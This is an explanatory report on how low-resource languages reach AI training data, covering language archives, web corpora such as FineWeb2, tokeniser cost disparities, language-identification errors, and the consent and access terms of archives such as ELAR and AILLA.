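# Low-resource languages in AI training and the representation of values

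## Low-resource languages, language archives and how text becomes model behaviour

People speak roughly 7,000 languages, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text in a small number of them. Most of the world's languages are low-resource, meaning they have little digital text or speech usable for training. Linguists have been recording, transcribing and translating many of these languages for more than a century, and archives hold the results under conditions that researchers and communities have set. Whether a low-resource language appears in a model's training data, and in what form, affects how well the model handles it. It may also affect whose values the model represents, though this is harder to show.

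### What counts as low-resource

Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist interviewed by Stanford University (2025), defines low-resource languages as ones with limited computer-readable data. He says a language can be low-resource for three reasons. It may have few speakers, it may have many speakers but little digital material, or it may have both speakers and data but nobody with the means to do computational work on it. The label can therefore cover widely spoken languages, and Rahman, Bowlin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Linguistically-Aware and Language-Independent Tokenization for Large Language Models (LLMs)*, apply it to Bengali, which has over 300 million speakers.

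Researchers have never agreed on what makes a language low-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found definitions based on political and economic circumstances, people and equipment, artifacts such as datasets and dictionaries, and how much say a community has over the technology. Languages that are alike by one of these criteria can differ by another. A common scale of data availability puts Cherokee in the same class as Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland. Yet Cherokee has better digital support, even though it has about 2,000 speakers and Kalaallisut has about 50,000.

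Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, objects to the term "low resource". In the slides for *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), Mahelona prefers "under resourced" and writes that it is "insulting to call a language community low resource" while native speakers are alive. On this view, living speakers are the main resource, and the language lacks investment. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) makes a similar argument from grammar, saying that "low resource" sounds like a permanent property of the language, whereas "low-resourced" describes a state that outside factors produce and can change. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) objects instead that researchers apply the undefined term to almost anything other than English. Mahelona seems right about causes, but "low-resource" remains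 the usual technical term, and it is harmless enough if it means only that there is little usable training data.

### What linguists record and what an archive adds

Documentary linguists make lasting, annotated records of how people use a language. They work with speakers, often for years, recording stories, conversations, songs and explanations of how to do things. They traditionally produce a grammar, a dictionary and a collection of annotated recordings.

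The annotation is often interlinear glossed text, which gives each sentence a word-by-word grammatical analysis and a translation. For the Swahili sentence *nilisoma kitabu*, the analysis splits the first word into *ni-* (I), *-li-* (past) and *-soma* (read), and glosses *kitabu* as "book". The translation is "I read a book". The sentences and their translations, without the analysis, are parallel text, the usual training data for machine translation. Transcribing and annotating recordings is slow, so collections tend to hold much more audio than transcript.

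A language archive preserves such records and controls who may use them and how. It keeps the files readable as formats change, and its catalogue records who is speaking, where and when. The depositor, usually the researcher who made the recordings, sets conditions on their use. Two principles now challenge that arrangement. Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have authority over data about them, including their languages. Free, prior and informed consent means that a people, as well as its individual members, agrees beforehand, without pressure and knowing how the data will be used.

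Even a willing community may end up with far less training material than it recorded. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* quotes a speech project on Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, that recorded 24 hours of audio. Community members said it would be inappropriate to use the voices of speakers who had died, and the final corpus contained 3.46 hours.

### Collecting and sorting the text

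Developers gather most training text by copying public web pages in bulk, then add books, computer code and licensed collections. To put their language on the web, speakers need fonts, keyboards and software that displays their script. *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, a white paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that over 6,000 of the 7,000-plus living languages lack support on mainstream devices, operating systems and browsers. Speakers of unsupported languages often switch to English or Spanish when they type. The elders whose speech a community values most may be the least likely to be online.

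The text that does get online can be lopsided. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) lists poor and unrepresentative data as a problem alongside scarcity. One study in the Zeno's Paradox review chose languages with around 10,000 or fewer available Bible verses, which suggests how much this field relies on Bible translations. A Bible translation contains the language's words and grammar but little that its speakers composed themselves.

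A language-identification program then labels each page. It has labels only for languages it was given samples of, so pages in any other language are labelled as a neighbouring language or discarded. Even when a language has a label, the label is less reliable if the language is rare. Suppose a crawl of one billion pages includes 1,000 in a small language. If the program finds all 1,000 but also gives that label to one in every 10,000 of the other pages, it adds about 100,000 wrong pages, and 99% of the resulting corpus is not in that language. A developer who inspects the corpus may reasonably discard all of it.

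Quality filters then discard spam, boilerplate and garbled text. They work best when built for the language. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, in *Proceedings of the Second Workshop on Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), had a large language model annotate Romanian texts, trained a small scoring model on those annotations, and got better results from pretraining on the filtered text. This method requires a model that already handles the language well. Without one, developers fall back on rules tuned for larger languages, which can misclassify unfamiliar spelling or very long words as noise.

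### Splitting text into tokens

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes (the units in which computers store text). Most tokenisers get their list of tokens from a procedure called byte-pair encoding. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) illustrates it with the phrase "she shakes shoes". The procedure starts with single characters, finds the most frequent neighbouring pair, *s* and *h*, and merges them into a new token, *sh*. Next it merges the space with *sh*, then *e* with *s*. A real tokeniser repeats this many thousands of times on a large sample of text, after which the list is fixed.

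English dominates the sample, so common English words get their own tokens, while even a single letter in a rare script may be split into several. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a word for "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar. The word consists of one consonant and three diacritics, and GPT-4's tokeniser split it into nine tokens, compared with one for the English "you".

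For whole sentences the best recent figures come from Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*. They used 2,009 sentences that professional translators had put into many languages, so that the content stays the same while the language changes. On the tokeniser that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and kept for GPT-5, the average English sentence takes 26.09 tokens. Santali, an Indian language with its own script, Ol Chiki, needs 13.72 times as many:

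26.09 × 13.72 ≈ 358 tokens for the same sentence.

Commercial providers charge by the token, so at the same price per token, a Santali speaker pays almost fourteen times as much as an English speaker for the same text. Equivalent answers also take longer to generate, and less text fits in the context window, the amount a model can take in at once. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 4,900 of these sentences in English and about 360 in Santali.

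None of this is inherent in Santali. The tokeniser of Sarvam-30B, a model from an Indian company, needs only 1.81 times its own English count, or about 48 tokens. Here are the ratios that Arimbur and colleagues report for four languages, each relative to English on the same tokeniser:

| Language (script) | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
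| Mizo (Latin) | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Odia (Odia) | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

OpenAI doubled the size of its tokenizer's vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Hindi's token ratio fell by two thirds and Odia's by more than half, while Santali's rose. A larger vocabulary evidently helps a language only if some of the new tokens belong to that language.

A controlled experiment in *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) supports that reading. Serval trained tokenisers that differed only in how much French their sample contained, so differences in their token counts can be attributed to the amount of French. With no French in the sample, French text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English. With a quarter of the sample in French, the ratio fell to 1.17, and adding more French lowered it only slightly. French is a large language, so the experiment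 does not show how little text would be enough for a small one.

Using the Latin alphabet only partly protects a language from high token counts, as Mizo's row shows. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that Yoruba needed 2.37 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o's tokeniser, while *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) found a ratio of 1.85 on the same tokeniser. Somide's is probably the better general figure because it uses professional translations, whereas Roy and colleagues used machine translations of 120 short items about Python programming.

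Tokenisers also tend to split words without regard to their meaningful parts. *How can NLP Help Revitalize Endangered Languages?* (2022) trained tokenisers on Cherokee and found that their splits poorly matched an expert analysis of 372 words from a published collection of Cherokee narratives. It suggested using the expert analysis as training material, which is a small example of how language documentation can provide data that a web crawl cannot.

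### Pretraining and transfer

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text one token at a time. Each wrong prediction slightly changes the model's internal numbers, so a language that makes up a millionth of the text causes roughly a millionth of the changes. Developers can raise that share by repeating the text they have. NE-BERT, a model for nine languages of Northeast India, was trained on repeated text in Pnar (1,002 sentences) and Kokborok (2,463). Repetition gives those sentences more weight but doesn't add words or constructions they lack.

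The evidence conflicts on how much of a model's weakness in a small language comes from thin data and how much from bad tokenisation. Somide compared the number of tokens needed for 15 African languages, relative to English, with GPT-4o's scores on three benchmarks and found practically no correlation (r = 0.04). Amharic needed 7.36 times as many tokens as English and averaged 59% accuracy, while Wolof needed only 1.52 times as many and averaged 37%. Somide attributes the differences in accuracy to the amount of training text. This is plausible, but the study did not measure that amount and covered only 15 languages and one model. According to Serval's summary, *The Token Tax* (2025), by Lundin and colleagues, found that more tokens per word predicted lower accuracy across 16 African languages. Wolof scored poorly despite its relatively efficient tokenisation, but it is still unclear whether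 inefficient tokenisation itself lowers accuracy.

Models would perform much worse in small languages without cross-lingual transfer, in which a model applies what it learned from one language to another. A model that has learned arithmetic from English text can often do it in Swahili. Transfer is strongest between closely related languages, but it can also cause a model to replace the smaller language's words and grammar with those of the larger one. Roumak Das, in *Proceedings of the Second Workshop on Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, tested models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 on Kamtapuri, a language of North Bengal that shares a script and much vocabulary with Bengali. The models translated it with up to 88% accuracy. When asked to write it, they produced its distinctive grammar 0% of the time, compared with more than 96% on a Standard Bengali control. Five worked examples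 in the prompt raised the Kamtapuri figure to 10%, and in 71% of cases the models replaced Kamtapuri words with Bengali ones.

Das interprets this as a bias towards the dominant standard rather than a lack of knowledge. The translation score does not establish this, because a good reader of Bengali could guess much of a Kamtapuri sentence without knowing Kamtapuri grammar. Either way, the model appears to understand Kamtapuri speakers but answers them in their neighbours' language.

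### Post-training

After pretraining alone, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones. Post-training, the later training on examples and on human or AI judgments, shapes how it answers and what it refuses. The effect on refusals can be measured by the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines.

This stage needs people who can write good answers in a language and judge bad ones, and developers seldom hire them for a language with few paying users. Instead, they rely on the model to apply what it learned from English examples to the other language, or they translate the examples. Even for Bangla, also called Bengali, the BanglaLlama family of models was trained on 224,000 translated instruction examples. A translated example teaches a model to answer in Bangla, but whoever produced the original chose the question and decided what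 a good answer was.

### Three senses of value representation

"The model represents a community's values" can mean three different things. The Senavi, an imaginary island people of 3,000, have a firm rule that households without a boat choose first from large catches of fish.

The training data may contain the values, for example if a linguist has archived forty Senavi stories, several of which include the rule, and a developer has obtained the transcripts with permission. Anyone with access to the data could check this by searching it. But the data can include Senavi text without including the values. If the only Senavi text is a translated Gospel, the model has been trained on Senavi sentences but on nothing about the catch.

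The model may describe the values accurately. For example, it may correctly answer a question in English about how the Senavi divide a catch. That answer could come entirely from an anthropologist's article in English, even if the training data contained no Senavi text. Testing the accuracy of such descriptions means comparing the model's answers with what people themselves report, for instance in the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of social, moral and political values. However, the Senavi are such a small group that a national sample would include few of them, if any.

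Or the values may influence how the model behaves. If a Senavi cooperative asks for a draft plan to share the income from a new cold store, the model might give priority to households without boats, or it might divide the money by labour and investment, as a business textbook would. A model that recites the catch rule correctly when asked could still leave it out of every plan it drafts. Conversely, a model that has no information about the Senavi might first ask about local custom, because it was trained to do so in post-training, and then follow the answer. Under a stricter definition of influence, the Senavi rule would also have some effect on the model's advice to a fishing village in Norway.

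In all three senses, the phrase "the community's values" hides some disagreement. Young Senavi boat owners may think the rule is unfair, and an accurate description would have to include their view.

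## Counts of what is archived and what reaches training data

A community's stories can reach a model only if someone records them or writes them down and a developer obtains the text. Linguists have written full grammars of about 3,000 languages, but few of these languages have much text on the web. A training corpus built to cover as many languages as possible has 10,000 or more documents in only about 200.

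### Grammars and recordings

Glottolog, an online catalogue of the world's languages, classifies 7,902 languages by the fullest grammatical description of each. Of these, 2,001 have a grammar of more than 300 pages and 985 have a shorter one, so 38% have a full grammar. Another 1,972 have a grammar sketch, which brings the share with at least a sketch to 63%. For 1,048 languages, the best available work is narrower, such as a dictionary, a study of the sound system or a New Testament. The other 1,896, nearly a quarter, have a wordlist or less.

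These figures do not show how many languages have a dictionary. Glottolog ranks grammars above dictionaries and classifies each language by its highest-ranking work, so a language with both looks the same as one with only a grammar. The total also includes languages that nobody speaks any more, of which Glottolog lists 975.

Coverage is much thinner in some regions. In *The languages of Melanesia*, Hammarström found that 15.4% of Melanesian languages had a grammar and another 18.7% had a grammar sketch. That count is older than Glottolog's current one, so the gap may have narrowed.

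A grammar is mostly text about a language, with only a little text in the language itself. Hammarström and Nordhoff (2011), in *langdoc*, an account of the bibliography behind Glottolog, report that descriptive works are written in about 30 different languages. For example, a 1957 study of Kwangali, a language of Namibia and Angola, is in German. They also note that many such works are hard to obtain because they are scattered across the world's libraries. A developer who wanted to train on the 2,986 full grammars would first have to find and scan many of them.

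Recordings are harder to count because each archive has its own catalogue. The Open Language Archives Community (OLAC) combines many of these catalogues, with over 300,000 records in total, and reports that they cover half of the world's living languages. That share is approximate, since *OLAC revamp*, a work plan from the endangered-language archive network DELAMAN, still lists identifying defunct repositories and dead links as a task.

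Individual archives publish firmer figures. Three Australian universities run PARADISEC, which holds 18,500 hours of audio and 4,000 hours of video in 1,400 languages, mainly from the Pacific. ELAR, the Endangered Languages Archive, has material in over 550 endangered languages from more than 70 countries. Adding the two language counts could overstate the total, because some languages may be in both archives.

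Even these holdings are small by the standards of AI training. Suppose that each hour of PARADISEC's audio contains 6,000 words, or 100 a minute, which may be generous for a collection that includes singing. Then:

18,500 hours × 6,000 words = 111 million words, or about 79,000 words per language.

That is roughly one novel for each language, while Icelandic has a corpus of 2.7 billion words, according to *The Ethical Question* (Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues, 2024). Reaching 111 million words would also require transcribing everything. In the talk *Using language archives*, Trilsbeek (2026), an archivist at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, lists missing or partial transcription among the problems archive users face.

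### Languages in web corpora

Many training corpora are built from the archives of Common Crawl, a foundation that copies public web pages and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl identifies each page's language with a program called CLD2 and publishes a table of each language's share of pages. CLD2 recognises 160 languages, including extinct ones such as Gothic and Sumerian, so thousands of living languages cannot appear in the table.

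Many of the languages that do appear have tiny shares. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated summary of Common Crawl's table for an August 2026 crawl, lists 122 language codes below 0.1%. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, has 0.0127% of pages, and Amharic, with about 35 million, has 0.0046%. In a crawl the size of October's, those shares would be about 274,000 pages in Gujarati and 99,000 in Amharic. Cherokee, Kashmiri and Swati are listed at 0.0000%, which would be fewer than about 1,100 pages each in a crawl of that size. The summary's total of 1.7 billion speakers is much less certain than the shares, because its automated search found speaker numbers for only seven of the codes.

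Corpus builders can do better than CLD2 by using a program with more labels. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) processed 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to April 2024 into a free training corpus. They set aside the English documents, about 40% of the total, for a separate corpus and sorted the rest by language with GlotLID, which recognises 1,880 languages. Older corpora used programs with far fewer labels: 107 for mC4, 176 for CulturaX and 193 for HPLT2. A rise in the number of languages from one corpus to the next may therefore reflect a better sorting program rather than growth in what people publish.

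FineWeb2 contains 5 billion documents in 1,868 combinations of a language and a script, so a language written in two scripts counts twice. Most of these combinations have very little text:

| Inventory | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Glottolog | Languages with at least a grammar sketch | 4,958 |
| Glottolog | Languages with a full grammar | 2,986 |
| PARADISEC | Languages with archived material | 1,400 |
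| ELAR | Endangered languages with archived material | over 550 |
| FineWeb2 | Language–script pairs with any documents | 1,868 |
| FineWeb2 | Pairs with more than 100 documents | 1,226 |
| FineWeb2 | Pairs with more than 1,000 documents | 474 |
| FineWeb2 | Pairs with at least 10,000 documents | 203 |

The rows can be compared only roughly, partly because linguists disagree about where one language ends and another begins. Nordhoff and Hammarström (2011), in *Glottolog/Langdoc*, give the example of Quechua, which some linguists treat as one language with dialects and others as a family of 2, 6 or 46 languages. But drawing the boundaries differently would not close a gap as wide as the one between 2,986 and 203.

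### How languages get into archives and corpora

Hammarström and Nordhoff recount that, for much of the past two centuries, missionaries, colonial officials, travellers and anthropologists described small languages, as did linguists. They had gone to these places for other reasons and described the languages spoken there. PARADISEC's holdings partly reflect a later stage of that history, since the archive concentrates on rescuing field tapes from the 1950s and 1960s.

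Documentation projects now give priority to the most endangered and least described languages, according to *Simultaneous Visualization of Language Endangerment and Language Description*. But there are far more endangered languages than projects, so which languages get documented still depends a good deal on the interests of individual linguists.

Harvey (2025), in *Assessing the Digital Repository*, describes how recordings of three languages of north-central Tanzania came to be funded and archived. Harvey began recording Gorwaa as a master's student in Dar es Salaam, and in 2015 won a grant from a programme that funds the documentation of endangered languages. Another grant in 2019 extended the work to the neighbouring languages Hadza and Ihanzu. ELAR now holds 553 hours of Gorwaa, 282 of Ihanzu and 226 of Hadza, which has only about 1,000 speakers. Harvey thinks endangerment was perhaps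 the biggest reason the projects were funded. A neighbouring language that parents were still teaching to all their children would presumably have had a weaker case for funding.

A language gets into a web corpus when people publish in it. Wiechetek and colleagues call the number of speakers the main factor in how much text a language has, and their figures for the Nordic countries support this. South Sámi, an Indigenous language of Norway and Sweden, has about 500 speakers and a corpus of 2 million words, or 4,000 words per speaker, the same as Norwegian. Inari Sámi, spoken in Finland, has over 10,000 words per speaker but only about 3 million words in total. Speakers of these two Sámi languages could hardly be expected to write much more.

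Outside the Nordic countries, speaker numbers are a poor guide to how much text a language has. Gujarati has roughly 200 times as many native speakers as Icelandic, but a very small share of the web. Gujarati speakers may do much of their reading and writing online in English or Hindi, whereas the Icelandic state teaches, publishes and governs in Icelandic. State support can also add text directly. Wiechetek and colleagues say Norwegian leads Swedish and Finnish because Norway's national library has digitised everything ever published in the country. State policy can also reduce how much people write in a language. Harvey reports that Ihanzu people are not allowed to speak their language at school, which makes them less likely to learn to write it.

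Many languages have no agreed way of writing. *Oral to Web* (Rashid, 2026) describes a project in Bangladesh that collected about 107 hours of transcribed audio in 42 mostly oral language varieties. Many of these varieties have no standard spelling, so the team transcribed the speech in the International Phonetic Alphabet. Linguists can use such transcriptions easily, but a model trained on them would learn a form of the language that almost nobody uses to write messages or web pages.

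Rengmitcha, one of the 42 varieties, has about six remaining speakers. It now has recordings but hardly any presence on the web. Kalamang, a language of New Guinea, has a full grammar but almost no web text. Cherokee has published narratives with expert word-by-word analysis, yet its share of Common Crawl rounds to zero. Hadza, Gorwaa and Ihanzu are also well archived and may well be missing from the web too, but good archiving alone does not prove that.

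Languages such as Icelandic and Norwegian have billions of words in corpora, but endangered-language archives have little reason to collect them. Some small languages also have web text but little documentation. A New Testament is enough to put a language into a corpus, and according to Glottolog's figures, it is about the fullest description available for some languages.

### Wrong labels

The corpus counts rely on language labels, which are often wrong. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, cite an audit by Kreutzer and colleagues (2022) that found many incorrect automatically assigned labels in large multilingual datasets. To measure how well current programs identify languages, they asked speakers of 109 languages to label lines of web text, then ran eight language-identification programs on the same lines.

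Each program's score is its F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if the program finds most of a language's lines and seldom labels other text as that language. Most programs scored in the 60s, even when averaged over only the languages they supported. GlotLID, the program behind FineWeb2, scored 68.6 on the 96 languages it covered. It scored 93.0 on Bible verses, which make up most of its training data for many small languages. The two tests cover different languages, so the type of text does not explain the whole 24-point gap, but scores on clean text do overstate how well these programs work on web text.

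Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a blog post announcing the results, gives examples of language-labelling errors. One program labelled an English footnote as Dagbani, a language of Ghana, apparently because the footnote contained a Nigerian name. French headings from a holiday-rental review were labelled as Maltese, and a list of Chinese references was labelled as Hebrew.

Some of the errors are disagreements about what to call a language. When two annotators labeled the same line differently, more than half of the cases involved two kinds of Arabic, such as Egyptian Arabic and Modern Standard Arabic. The researchers could show annotators only pages that existing programs had already assigned to a language, because a random sample of the web would have contained almost nothing in smaller languages. The test therefore excluded pages that every program had missed, so the true error rates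 for the smallest languages are probably higher than the published ones.

In some of the corpora that Penedo and colleagues built for small languages related to a larger one, more than 90% of the documents were in the larger language. The team listed words that are common in each language and rare in others, and counted the documents that contained none of them. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents had none of the listed words. The team removed most of these documents from those languages, but kept any whose web address suggested the right language. In a manual check of three languages, the share of documents in the right language had risen by almost 30% in some cases.

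After this cleaning, the corpus contains 1,868 language–script pairs. This count is still an upper limit, because a pair can be listed with only a handful of documents, some of them in another language.

### Bibles and encyclopedias

Correctly labelled text can still come from a narrow range of sources. In 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script pairs, or 70%, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Similar sources are used in speech technology, where Meta built models for over a thousand languages from recordings of the New Testament.

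The sorting program, GlotLID, is partly responsible for the 70%. For many small languages it was trained only on the Bible, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues report that it tends to pick out religious text when it sorts mixed web pages. A football blog in the same language uses different words and looser spelling, so the program is more likely to give it another label. FineWeb2 therefore probably exaggerates how prominent scripture is in the online text of small languages, though it is certainly prominent. Developers who want to include text like the football blog would need examples of ordinary writing to train a better program, and current programs are bad at finding those examples.

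Common Crawl has instead asked volunteers for web addresses in languages other than English. Thom Vaughan, an engineer there, reports that 67 people contributed over 4,700. The crawler can follow links from these addresses to further pages, so the effort may add more pages than that, but it is still small compared with a crawl of two billion pages.

Wikipedia articles cover more ordinary subjects than scripture does, and anyone can write them, but in small languages the writers often do not speak the language well. Wiechetek and colleagues cite a 2021 study of 45 Wikipedias in Indigenous languages of the Arctic and its surroundings, which found that only seven had native speakers among their authors. Penedo and colleagues used Wikipedia to list the most common words in each language, but some editions contained so much English that many of the words listed were English.

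Machine translation lets someone who does not speak a language produce thousands of articles in it, as happened on the Greenlandic Wikipedia. When developers train a new model on those pages, it learns the translation program's mistakes as normal usage. These errors have more effect in a language with only 2 million words of text than in a large language, because there is less human writing to dilute them.

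It is much less clear how much text is machine-translated than how much is mislabelled. CommonLID's annotators marked which language a line was in, not whether a person had written it, and FineWeb2's 70% is a count of websites. The argument that machine-translated text harms small languages more than large ones is convincing, but it is not evidence of how much such text there already is.

### Text by learners and translators

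Wiechetek and colleagues mainly object to the idea that whatever text exists in a language must be a fair sample of it. They are linguists and developers at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, where they build spelling checkers and other tools for Sámi languages, and one of them is a native speaker of South Sámi. They say that most of the writers in the digital South Sámi collection learned the language at school, often in just a few hours a week, and that much of the text is translated from Norwegian or Swedish.

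The South Sámi for "I have red trousers" literally means "mine are red trousers", but writers influenced by Norwegian or Swedish use a verb meaning "own" instead. A model that learns from frequency will more often produce whichever construction is more common in its data. If learners and translators wrote most of that data, the model may more often produce the one that the language community regards as wrong.

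Spelling errors are also common. In one survey that the paper cites, 9.02% of South Sámi words were misspelt, compared with 0.65% in Icelandic. That is almost two errors per 20-word sentence in South Sámi. By the paper's own count, 13.4% of sentences in the larger corpus contain a misspelt word. The samples or definitions presumably differ, because at almost two errors per sentence, far more than 13.4% of sentences would contain one. On either figure, South Sámi text has many more errors than English, where the researchers estimate that fewer than 1% of sentences contain a misspelt word.

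They also tested a machine translation system on a newspaper report about a protest in Oslo. Campaigners had blocked a road to demand the removal of two wind farms, which the Norwegian government itself had called a human rights violation. In the South Sámi output, the government appeared to be accusing others of violating human rights. A developer who collected the page for training without knowing South Sámi would not notice the error, though a bilingual reader probably would.

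Spelling checkers measure text against a written standard, and the standard for South Sámi dates only from the 1970s. Wiechetek and colleagues themselves say that standardisation is still under way. In a language with a few hundred speakers, many of those who write it will be learners, and some of what looks like error may be the form in which the language survives. These learners belong to the community, so it would be odd to call their writing unrepresentative of it.

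The objection is strongest when applied to grammar and to text that nobody in the community wrote. It is weaker for values, because an essay by a young Sámi writer who misspells every tenth word may express Sámi concerns far better than a flawless translation of a Norwegian government report.

Unfortunately, the translated reports are easier to get than original writing in Sámi. When UiT and the Norwegian Sámi Parliament assembled their Sámi corpus, the texts they could use without an agreement came mainly from government and parliamentary sites, and most were translations. To include journalism, they needed the consent of the Sámi newspaper *Ávvir*, which donated every volume since 1996. Much of the copyrighted material remains in a closed part of the corpus. A web crawler that collects only openly available text will therefore get much more administrative prose than writing by Sámi journalists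 and authors for Sámi readers.

### Limits of the counts

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of leading closed models do not publish the mix of languages in their training data. FineWeb2 gives a fair idea of what a developer could collect from the public web up to April 2024, but a particular model may have been trained on more or less than that. A company can add text by licensing books, transcribing audio or paying people to write. It can also discard most small languages, and Penedo and colleagues observe that developers often build models only for languages with plenty of data. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from an open corpus whether a given model was trained on, say, Ihanzu.

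The amount of text in a corpus also does not indicate whose opinions it contains. The Bangladesh corpus has 85,792 entries, all based on Bengali texts that the project supplied. Speakers of each language translated the same words, sentences and conversations, including a scene about marriage and one in which a mother teaches her daughter to cook. This makes the languages easy to compare and gives developers parallel text. But because the project chose the content, the entries contain little evidence of what any of the communities think about marriage or raising daughters.

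Harvey mentions a Hadza recording in which Stephano Langa remembers his parents telling him to be proud of being Hadza. In a total of archived hours, this recording counts the same as an equally long one of someone reading out a list of animal names.

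## The terms on which languages are archived

An AI developer who wanted the Hadza recordings would have to get them from ELAR and accept its terms of use. Those terms, and similar ones at other archives, show fairly clearly what users may do with a recording. They are weaker evidence of what the speakers agreed to, because the speakers made that agreement with the linguist in the field, often years earlier. Agreements from before the 2020s are very unlikely to mention large language models.

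### Consent in the field

Linguists are supposed to agree with the people they record on whether to record and who may hear the result. Seyfeddinipur, Ameka and colleagues (2019), in *Public access to research data in language documentation*, recommend discussing access through concrete examples, such as whether only the family may hear a story, or also people from a neighbouring village or a government official, and whether everyone in the community has the right to tell it. The linguist then documents the answers in writing or as a spoken statement, and the archive keeps the agreed access level with the recording.

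Informed consent about access to recordings is hard to obtain. Clan membership or gender may determine who can give permission for a song, and rival groups may each claim that authority. People also change their minds, so a recording that nobody objected to at first can become sensitive later. In places with little or no internet access, the linguist has to explain what it would mean for anyone in the world to be able to listen. Seyfeddinipur and colleagues, a group of linguists and archivists, concede that truly informed consent about access may be unachievable in some or perhaps many cases. They suggest leaning towards restricting access, at least early in the research.

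Everyday conversation can be riskier to publish than a well-known story. Nathan (2013), in *Access and Accessibility at ELAR*, points out that as a language retreats from public life, its speakers use it more and more for private, local and secret matters. Documentary linguists most value spontaneous speech, so they tend to record the kind of talk that could embarrass or harm the speakers. ELAR therefore had linguists ask about sensitivity and access for each recording.

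Archives rely on depositors to get speakers' permission. AILLA is an archive for the Indigenous languages of Latin America. In *Graded Access Levels*, it tells depositors to ask every contributor whether the archive may put their work online and whether it should limit who can use it. If the depositor marks the material as public, AILLA assumes that the speakers gave permission. The label is decent evidence that they did not object to publication, but it does not show that anyone asked them about AI.

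### Depositors, stewards and the dead

ELAR sets an access level for every file. Anyone browsing the archive can use open files, anyone who registers can use "user" files, and only people who have requested and received access can use "subscriber" files. Registration is free, takes a few minutes and gives access to most of the archive. An earlier version, which Nathan describes, also had a role for community members, so a depositor could admit the speakers' families while keeping other people out. The current levels have no such category, though the same people could presumably get access as subscribers.

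ELAR's terms, as they stood in April 2024, do not mention AI but would heavily restrict its use of the collections. Users promise to use the materials only for non-commercial private research or education, and not to transfer them to any other person or equipment. Anything else needs written agreement from the steward responsible for the collection and any other rights holders.

ELAR also defines "materials" to include anything derived from the data. Read literally, this covers a model trained on Gorwaa recordings, so the researcher who trained it would need written permission to give it to anyone, including Gorwaa speakers. Whoever drafted the definition was probably thinking of transcripts and edited clips.

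Under these terms, speakers have a formal say only if they hold rights, and often they don't. Seyfeddinipur and colleagues note that copyright in documentation usually goes to the person who made the recording. *Guidance for Data Governance Decisions*, from the Language Data Commons of Australia, a national research project, explains that in Australia copyright in a sound recording belongs to its maker. The maker is typically whoever owns the recording equipment, which in academic work is usually a university. Since 2005, performers have co-owned the copyright in recordings of their performances, with some exceptions. The right to license a 1970s recording may therefore belong to a university where nobody has met the speaker's family.

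Control can also move to the archive over time, as AILLA's access levels show:

| AILLA level | Who may use the material | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone with an account who accepts the conditions | It stays public |
| 2. Curation in progress | People who have the depositor's password | The depositor renegotiates every five years, or AILLA decides |
| 3. Temporary embargo | No ordinary users until a set date | It becomes public |
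| 4. Controlled | People who get permission from the depositor or another controller | If the controller does not reply, the archive's manager decides |

These rules prevent a collection from staying locked permanently because its depositor has stopped responding. AILLA's licence agreement commits it to considering the interests of the language community when it makes these decisions. The agreement also lets AILLA authorise research, education and "other reasonable non-commercial purposes", within the depositor's access conditions. A university could argue that training a non-commercial model is such a purpose, and AILLA would have to decide whether it was reasonable.

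Old recordings often have no record of consent. Seyfeddinipur and colleagues recommend making them public by default, unless there are legal restrictions or concerns about sensitivity, and removing them if anyone is aggrieved. AILLA tells depositors to use their "best judgement" if contributors have died, and it accepts a lack of informed consent as grounds for restricting access.

A policy of removal on request works only if the right people know that the recording exists. Seyfeddinipur and colleagues themselves note that they may not, because internet access is poor, the catalogue is in a foreign language, or they have never heard of the archive. At ELAR, people who object must also explain why they are the right person to ask. If the request succeeds, ELAR can withdraw the file and leave a note in its place, but it cannot remove the file from a model that a developer has already trained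 on it.

### The dispute over open access

Linguists were arguing about openness before AI developers wanted their recordings. Funders had begun to expect researchers to publish their data as well as their articles. The Berlin Declaration, a statement of principles for open access, asks authors to grant everyone an irrevocable right to use their work for any responsible purpose.

The case for open archives is strong. Other linguists can check a claim about a language only if they can hear the recordings, which public money has often paid for. In the past, researchers have also kept recordings where the speakers' descendants could not get at them. Seyfeddinipur and colleagues warn that "community sensitivity" is too easy an excuse for restricting access. Some researchers hold back data for fear that someone else will publish on it first.

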